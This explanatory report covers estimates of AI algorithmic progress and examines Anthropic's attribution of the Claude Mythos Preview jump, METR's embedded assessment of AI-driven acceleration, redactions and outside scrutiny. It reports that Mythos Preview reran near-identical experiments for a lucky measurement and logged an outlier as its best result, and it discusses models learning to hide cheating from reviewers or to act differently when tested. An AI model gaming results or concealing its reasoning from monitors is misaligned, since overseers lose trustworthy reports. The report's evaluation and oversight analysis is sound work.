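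Their figures can also be used to estimate how much of the progress came from better methods. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3, slightly more than half. Given the uncertainty in k, the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches a similar split with a different measure, the time people take to complete professional tasks with an AI model's help. It attributes 56% of the reduction in that time to compute and 44% to everything else, including users learning to work with the models.

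### When a method works better at larger scale

If methods became ten times as efficient each year, those behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not that different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the gains by training small models and changing one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the normalisation. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The measured gain was 7.9-fold, because the benefits of the changes overlapped.

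The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at several sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extending both curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gave these figures, from the 2026 revision of the paper:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
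|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | About 3,360-fold |

The better balance between model size and data came from a correction to the scaling laws. An influential 2020 recipe implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. Later research, known as Chinchilla, found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The 2020 recipe did little harm to small models but wasted more and more compute as models grew.

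Together, these two changes account for 88% of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Both save more at larger scale, so the measured efficiency of a method can keep rising for years after its invention just because developers spend more on each run. As with changes A and B, there is no unique way to divide the credit between the method and the compute.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this work. The largest Transformer tested had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results have to be extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They ran no experiments on data quality, and their study does not cover reasoning models.

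Their results also show that the rate of progress depends on the starting point. If mixture-of-experts Transformers are trained with more compute each year, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. Someone comparing a new model with its immediate predecessor is usually comparing two Transformers, so they learn almost nothing from the gain from replacing LSTMs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that this is a reason, though a weak one, to distrust forecasts that project past efficiency gains forward.

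### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design separately. They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. Because they set the compute, recipe and data themselves, their study avoids Whitfill's selection problem.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times. Together, the newest recipe and data improved efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

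Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text and need far more text overall. They also argue that many changes to model design were valuable because those changes made very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small models can't measure. Their test consisted mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and they left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

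### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022 to 2025 | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
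| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Much of the spread comes from what each figure includes. Patel and Han's small models can't benefit fully from methods that work best at scale. The 3.5-fold figure leaves out each company's private advantages, while the sixfold figure includes them. Only Epoch AI's guess is meant to cover post-training fully. It is partly a judgement because companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to calculate a trend.

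Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known estimates of progress, all about three- or fourfold a year, and argues that they describe different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

### From a trend to one model's jump

All these figures are averages over years, and individual models differ widely from them. If shared progress raises efficiency 3.5-fold a year, six months of it has the same effect as slightly less than doubling the compute, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 55%. Yet Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after allowing for developer and period, a difference large enough to raise a score of 50% to 78%. Some of this difference comes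 from errors in the compute figures and from including models built for special purposes, but much of an individual jump could still come from something specific to that model.

A single comparison between models also can't reliably show how fast methods are improving. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that if methods improved fivefold every month, they would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

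In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the growth of efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in their field, and ask the companies to publish it. Even the ratio of a new model's training compute to its predecessor's would help. Suppose a developer revealed that the model that scored 69% used three times as much training compute as its predecessor, which scored 50%. With a slope of 0.79, compute would explain about half of the gain. The share would be 28% with the slope for larger models and 65% with the slope for smaller ones.

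## How did Anthropic explain its 2026 jump, and what did METR find?

Averages over hundreds of models don't show what caused any single jump, and outsiders rarely get to examine one closely. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented exception. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model was well above the company's earlier trend and credited human research for the gain. From August to October, METR staff worked inside the company with access to internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that most of the acceleration came from AI. The two accounts mostly cover different models and months, so they conflict less than they seem to.

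### Why Anthropic had to explain the jump

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company decided not to release it generally and offered it only to partners that maintain important software. In the system card, Anthropic reports a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. It describes the training only in general terms, as it does in its other system cards.

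Anthropic said more than usual about causes because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy has a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and wants the threshold to warn of it early. More staff, better tools or more chips could also double the pace, so the policy counts only the acceleration that comes from AI.

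Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models were far below the threshold. A model that failed at these tasks was unlikely to speed up research much. Mythos Preview did too well for this argument to work. In one task, it made the code for training a language model run 52 times as fast, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6. On every task, it beat the score that Anthropic considers equivalent to eight hours of human work. The company therefore started to measure the pace of progress.

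### How the slope test works

The AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few benchmarks and models connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared with scores on the public index. Outsiders can apply the same method to public data, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's figures.

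To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots each model's best score against time, leaving out models that did not set a new company record. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios ranging from 1.86 to 4.3.

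An invented example shows why the choice of breakpoint can matter so much. Suppose a company's models have been gaining one point a month, and the three models it released six, four and two months ago are all exactly on that trend line. The company then releases a model five points above the line. For simplicity, the slope after the breakpoint is the total gain since the breakpoint divided by the number of months.

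| Breakpoint | Gain since then | Points per month | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | 11 points | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Four months ago | 9 points | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two months ago | 7 points | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The new model is five months ahead of its trend in every row. The ratio changes only because the same five extra points are spread over more or fewer months.

One model is also not enough to tell whether Anthropic is now progressing faster or has made a single leap. If the company goes back to gaining one point a month, after a year it will have gained 19 points in the 14 months since the most recent breakpoint, and the ratio will have fallen from 3.5 to about 1.4. If the pace has doubled, the ratio will stay at 2 or above. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

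The score for Mythos Preview was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, leaving few that could measure how capable it was. Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models in turn, and describes the slope ratio as relatively stable in these checks. But Anthropic writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. Both statements could be true if the trend always bent upwards but by very different amounts. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths.

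Anthropic intends the test mainly to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that AI can't be doubling the pace of progress if the pace hasn't changed. This assumes that everything else has continued as before. If AI made researchers much faster just as the company's supply of chips began growing more slowly, the two effects could cancel out and leave the slope unchanged. This problem didn't apply in April, because the slope had clearly risen, but the test could not show why it rose.

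### The interviews behind the human attribution

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace. One came from interviews with the people who had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, they confirmed that they had done so without significant help from the less capable AI models of the time. In the card, Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are "research-sensitive".

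This is a partial training explanation. Anthropic attributes the gain to particular human discoveries, but it gives no amounts and doesn't say whether the discoveries concerned data, reinforcement learning or something else. Readers also can't tell how much of the bend the discoveries explain, because Anthropic claims only that "the gains we can identify" came from people, and there may be others that it could not identify.

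The researchers would know if a model had proposed the central idea, but they would find it much harder to judge how long the work would have taken if no AI had written test code or helped find bugs. Many small time savings could bring a discovery forward by weeks without anyone considering the help significant.

The card says external reviewers received additional detail, and refers readers to its section on outside testing. That section names METR and Epoch AI as having tested the model before release, but it does not say who saw the details of the attribution or whether they agreed with it.

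Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which it published later, gives some support to its account. The index estimates how much of the company's research and development AI carries out. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. With a share that small, AI is unlikely to have made the main discoveries behind Mythos Preview independently. But a model can speed up much of the work without leading any of it, so the figure doesn't rule out smaller contributions.

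### The other reasons

Anthropic also pointed out that the slope measures past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and nobody had yet seen how much Mythos Preview would help build its successors. This is a fair reason not to declare that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, but it has no bearing on what caused the jump, because an AI-driven acceleration would have been just as important if Opus 4.6 had caused it.

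Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who said on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company argued that progress had accelerated much less than this, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

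Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but a simple formula gives an idea of what it implies:

pace of progress = productivity^e

In this formula, e measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If productivity has to rise 40-fold for the pace of progress to double, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold rise makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. If e were 0.5, the same fourfold rise would double the pace, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number that readers can't check. The survey answers are also uncertain, because people are not good at estimating how long a task would have taken them without help.

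Finally, several claims of major AI discoveries turned out to be exaggerated. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff reported that Mythos Preview had made an important research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found real but smaller contributions. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that this check was one-sided, because it investigated claims of large AI contributions but did not look for contributions that nobody had noticed.

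Anthropic describes the four reasons as independent, but only the interviews directly address why Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. The productivity survey and the exaggerated claims concern what Mythos Preview contributed to Anthropic's research after the model was built.

### Could Mythos Preview replace a researcher?

Anthropic based its decision about the threshold mostly on its experience of using the model every day. Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In one of the failures the company cited, the model was trying to make some code run faster. After it ran out of improvements, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one unusually fast result as a new best, although it had noted a slower typical time.

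In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that fewer would have held these views if it had discussed the question with them.

External testers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem whose solution had never been published. It rediscovered four of the five key ideas, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and never found the fifth. The problem also had a clear test for success, which much research lacks.

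METR was already sceptical of this kind of evidence. In May it reviewed the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, a broader assessment that predated Mythos Preview and also relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey's sample small and its questions too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also thought that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

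The April attribution is plausible because the timing fits and the people Anthropic interviewed were in the best position to know where the main ideas came from. However, readers had to take Anthropic's word for almost all of it, and the company was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

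They saw far more than outsiders normally can. METR says this included measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in different areas, forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was accelerating its work. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the models' codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

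Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models point to a lasting acceleration rather than a single leap, because they continue the steeper trend. From the public models alone, he writes, someone could argue that progress had leapt once, at Mythos Preview, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. He had always doubted that reading but considered it valid, and he now thinks the internal models make it untenable. He reports that including them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the old rate, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

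### How much faster?

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, the company made as much progress in the following year as it would have made in nearly 23 months at the earlier pace, a gain of about 11 months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before.

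Other reasonable analyses give quite different results. The last column of the table below converts each pace that Bot Mutiny reports into months of progress at the old rate.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Extra progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times | 11 months |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 6 to 22 months |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1 to 23 months |
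| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 5 months |

The confidence interval starts at 1.5, but some of the other analyses give lower figures. A confidence interval assumes that the method is right, so it does not cover every doubt about the method. Allowing for this, METR judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News reports that METR's staff did not entirely agree.

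METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' data. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case Anthropic's scores may reflect real progress better than the combined data does.

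The estimate also applies only to "well-specified tasks", where the instructions are clear and the result is easy to judge. Anthropic's models might be improving more slowly at choosing what to research or deciding whether to trust a result. Mythos Preview's external testers had found that model weak at these kinds of judgement.

All the reported analyses show at least some acceleration, so the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is much stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled. Some experts had expected less. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

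### Why faster growth in compute doesn't explain it

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before, according to a passage quoted by The Indian Express. Compute could still explain much of Anthropic's progress both before and after October 2025, since the company could have used far more of it each year. But steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

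Compute growth would have to speed up a great deal. Suppose that compute used to grow fourfold a year and produced half of the progress, which is close to the share implied by Ho and colleagues' estimates. Better methods produced the other half. If methods kept improving at the old rate, compute would have to contribute 2.8 times as much as before to raise the total pace to 1.9 times the old one. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so compute would have to grow almost 50-fold a year instead of fourfold. METR's staff had seen the training compute figures and would almost certainly have noticed a change of that size.

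This is the most useful thing METR's assessment adds to the public evidence about causes. METR had the training compute figures, so it could rule out compute, which an outsider who saw only the AECI scores could not have done. It didn't need to publish the figures to do this.

However, METR's statement covers only training compute. A company can also speed up its research by giving staff more chips for experiments or by hiring more researchers. METR also looked at headcount, but it could not explain the remaining acceleration nearly as precisely as it could rule out training compute.

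### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI. Bot Mutiny describes this as a guess that METR considers substantially uncertain. METR based the estimate on interviews, usage data and Anthropic's internal records, after ruling out faster growth in training compute. It had no experiment to draw on, because measuring the difference would require Anthropic to take AI tools away from a comparable group of researchers for months.

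Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before, and three times the average for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's April survey.

METR had criticised such survey evidence in May, and informal polls are probably even less reliable. But even if productivity did rise 12-fold, Anthropic's reasoning in April suggests that progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast, with e at 0.19.

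METR's figures lead to a similar result. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72. Without it, the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. The close match may be a coincidence, because both calculations start from rough estimates.

If AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast, Anthropic is still below the doubling in its policy, which is measured against progress without AI, not against last year's progress. But this calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing between March 2024 and October 2025, when researchers already used it for programming. If AI had been responsible for a fifth of the progress in that period, Anthropic would now be moving about 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI.

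These small differences matter in the debate over whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it had, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz quotes her in his post and writes that he was not surprised. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised a company report on where Anthropic stood in relation to the policy.

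### Why both attributions could be right

In April, Anthropic credited people with the advances that produced Mythos Preview, an explanation that covers discoveries made before late February. METR reported in November that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, so its 80% figure applies to the pace of work eight months later.

METR's findings partly support the April account. METR thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows a similar change. Business Today reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By then, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic compiled these figures itself and acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

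METR measured the pace from October 2025, so the 1.9-fold figure includes the jump to Mythos Preview. But the 80% does not apply to all the extra progress in that year, so it does not show that AI had produced most of the jump in February.

In April, neither Anthropic nor anyone else knew how Mythos Preview would affect the development of later models, but METR's assessment also covers that later period. The steeper trend continued, and METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still directing the work, but METR saw some signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further.

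### Two versions of the August Risk Report

METR also examined what Anthropic had told the public in the meantime. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speedup had reached a factor of two.

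Anthropic also gave METR a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

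The public statement was accurate if Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 was right. But with an uncertainty of several tenths or more, the true factor would be almost as likely to be above two as below it. Someone who read only that the factor had not reached two could easily have thought that Anthropic was well below its threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The pace of AI development matters even when current models pose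 little risk, because it determines how much time remains to prepare for the next ones.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

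Anthropic allowed METR to publish the overall pace, the range of estimates and the conclusion about training compute, but withheld details of what was driving the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, so readers learn that METR found no significant bottlenecks but can't examine its reasons. KSL adds that the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

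Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In his statement, McCandlish said that the information was valuable to competitors and that publishing it might give them a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that the company was still weighing the decision.

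Both reasons are credible. If a particular way of using AI agents had doubled the pace of research, other developers could probably copy it fairly quickly. But Anthropic benefits commercially from the same secrecy, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted material.

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal for such an important question. Readers are still considerably better off than in April, when they had only Anthropic's own account. METR had less reason than Anthropic to favour one explanation, and it could compare what employees said with internal data.

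Anthropic is withholding part of the explanation for its faster progress, but publishing all the evidence would not have settled exactly how much AI contributed. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

A separate agreement gives METR more freedom to publish. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees a level of access to its systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish independent assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, but Anthropic can still redact a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of its models' architecture.

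## What can outside scrutiny establish without these details?

METR could rule out faster growth in training compute because Anthropic showed it the figures. Nearly everyone else has to judge a new model from published documents and the model's behavior. They can learn a good deal about its abilities this way, but much less about how its successor will perform, who could copy it, or whether its training data included test questions.

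### What access to a model shows

Anyone with a paid account can establish that a model has an ability by watching it use that ability. If Model B fixes a new bug that Model A can't fix, the developer doesn't need to confirm that Model B can do it. Users can also establish that a model is capable of a failure, such as deleting a user's files, by seeing it happen once.

Showing that a model won't do something is much harder than showing that it can. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and the model never takes a dangerous action. A model that took one in 0.3% of trials would still pass all 1,000 about one time in 20, so the testers can't confidently rule out a rate that high. Over a million similar uses, that rate would lead to about 3,000 dangerous actions.

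The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, doubts that results mean much beyond the settings testers used. Stanford's Anka Reuel told NPR that results are less accurate for groups of interacting agents than for single models, because more things can vary.

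Outsiders can run their own tests, but they often can't repeat the developer's. Wan and colleagues found that companies commonly published too little about their evaluations for anyone else to reproduce them.

### Will the next model jump too?

When both models used the new harness, Model B scored 18 points higher than Model A. Whether Model B's successor will gain as much depends on the cause. If most of the gain came from a larger pre-training run, the developer could plan an even larger one, within the limits of its chips and money. If the gain came from removing a fault in the old training data, the developer couldn't repeat it, because the fault would be gone.

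OpenAI gave outsiders some evidence about this in late 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plots the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two contain the same information. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the losses he gives correspond to these probabilities:

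| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite coming out almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This roughly explains how training contributed to a whole series of releases, which outsiders could not have worked out from benchmark scores.

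Pachocki also attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The flat stretch before GPT-5.3 may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens are typically longer and harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the newer models were better at predicting text than the plot suggests. OpenAI also measured loss on only a small amount of text.

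Even accurate loss figures would not show which abilities come next, and Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what they will be. METR had much more information about Anthropic, but its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times during its assessment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is not confident in its conclusion that nothing would prevent further progress over the next year.

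Someone who only needs a rough rate of progress can extrapolate from public scores without knowing what caused the gains. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, even though developers changed their methods considerably in that time. More recent scores might improve the forecast as much as training details would. A developer could publish the scores of its unreleased models, which METR used at Anthropic, without revealing how it trained them.

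### Could a rival reproduce the gain?

If a government restricts a dangerous model, the time it gains depends on how soon other developers could build a similar one. That depends on whether the jump in capability came from scarce hardware or from training tasks that others could write, and the model's scores would be the same in either case.

Outsiders can wait to see whether other companies catch up. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder and claimed that it matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta published no benchmarks to support the claim. If independent tests confirmed it, they would show that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure could reach that level, but not whether Meta had found the same methods as its rivals or whether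 a much poorer company could do the same. By then, the government would already have had to decide whether to restrict the first model.

### Did test questions leak into training?

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a model trained on test problems, as when Qwen completed partial mathematics problems word for word. But a model that can't do this may still have trained on a paraphrase or on a forum post that explains the solution, and outsiders can't search the training data to check.

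Most users don't need these details, because a new private test measures the ability whatever the training data contains. Evaluators can keep such tests hidden from the developer. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a benchmark whose administrators keep some prompts in reserve and rotate them, and an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. It also describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that uses secure computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. The computation took just over a minute, so this secrecy need not take much computing time.

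However, outsiders can't always use a new test to correct an old comparison. If the developer has withdrawn Model A, they can't run it on the new test, so the size of the jump to Model B remains uncertain.

### Does a safety finding apply to the next model?

Suppose testers find that Model A's written reasoning reliably reveals when it is cheating. If the developer makes Model B by giving Model A a little more training on spreadsheets, the finding probably still applies. But if the developer instead rewards the model for reasoning that looks honest to reviewers, Model B may learn to leave out signs of cheating. Testers might not notice the change, because they would hope to see reasoning that looks honest.

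When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it dealt with this kind of problem by giving OpenAI a list of questions called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities and its monitoring results were not misleading.

Evaluators can also repeat every important test on each new model, so that nobody has to assume an old result still applies. METR tests many models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Retesting works as long as the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Pachocki expects that as loss falls, models will become more aware of testing and training, and the main current methods of checking their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) will become less reliable.

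### When testing is enough

Most decisions about a model depend only on what it does. A company choosing between two models to help fix bugs should try both on its own software, and it would learn little more from their parameter counts. Even withholding a model from the public because it is too good at hacking requires only evidence of that ability.

Training information matters more for questions about models that don't exist yet or that outsiders can't test. These include how quickly to prepare for new abilities, how long a company's lead will last, and whether a developer should begin its next large training run. There are fewer of these questions than decisions customers make every day, but some of them affect everyone.

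### What different forms of access reveal

| Form of access | What it can reveal | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the developer or the law selects | Everyone |
| Paid interface | How the finished model behaves | Any customer |
| Confidential briefing | Answers to particular questions | A few evaluators |
| Evaluators inside the company | Training data, checkpoints, compute figures and staff's own accounts, where the agreement allows | A few evaluators, who publish what they may |
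| Published weights | Parameter count, architecture and internal activity | Anyone with the hardware |

Evaluators in a confidential briefing usually have to trust the developer's answers, but an evaluator inside the company may be able to check them against its records. If a developer says that a new method added ten points, an evaluator with access to the experiments can see whether anyone ran an ablation and how large the test model was.

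Publishing a model's weights lets the largest number of people examine it in detail. For some questions, though, a few people with access to the company's records could learn more than thousands of researchers with only the weights.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

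So far Anthropic has gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. At the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR has the third, which includes access to internal systems. Even METR can't see the models' architecture, so it may not be able to confirm a parameter count.

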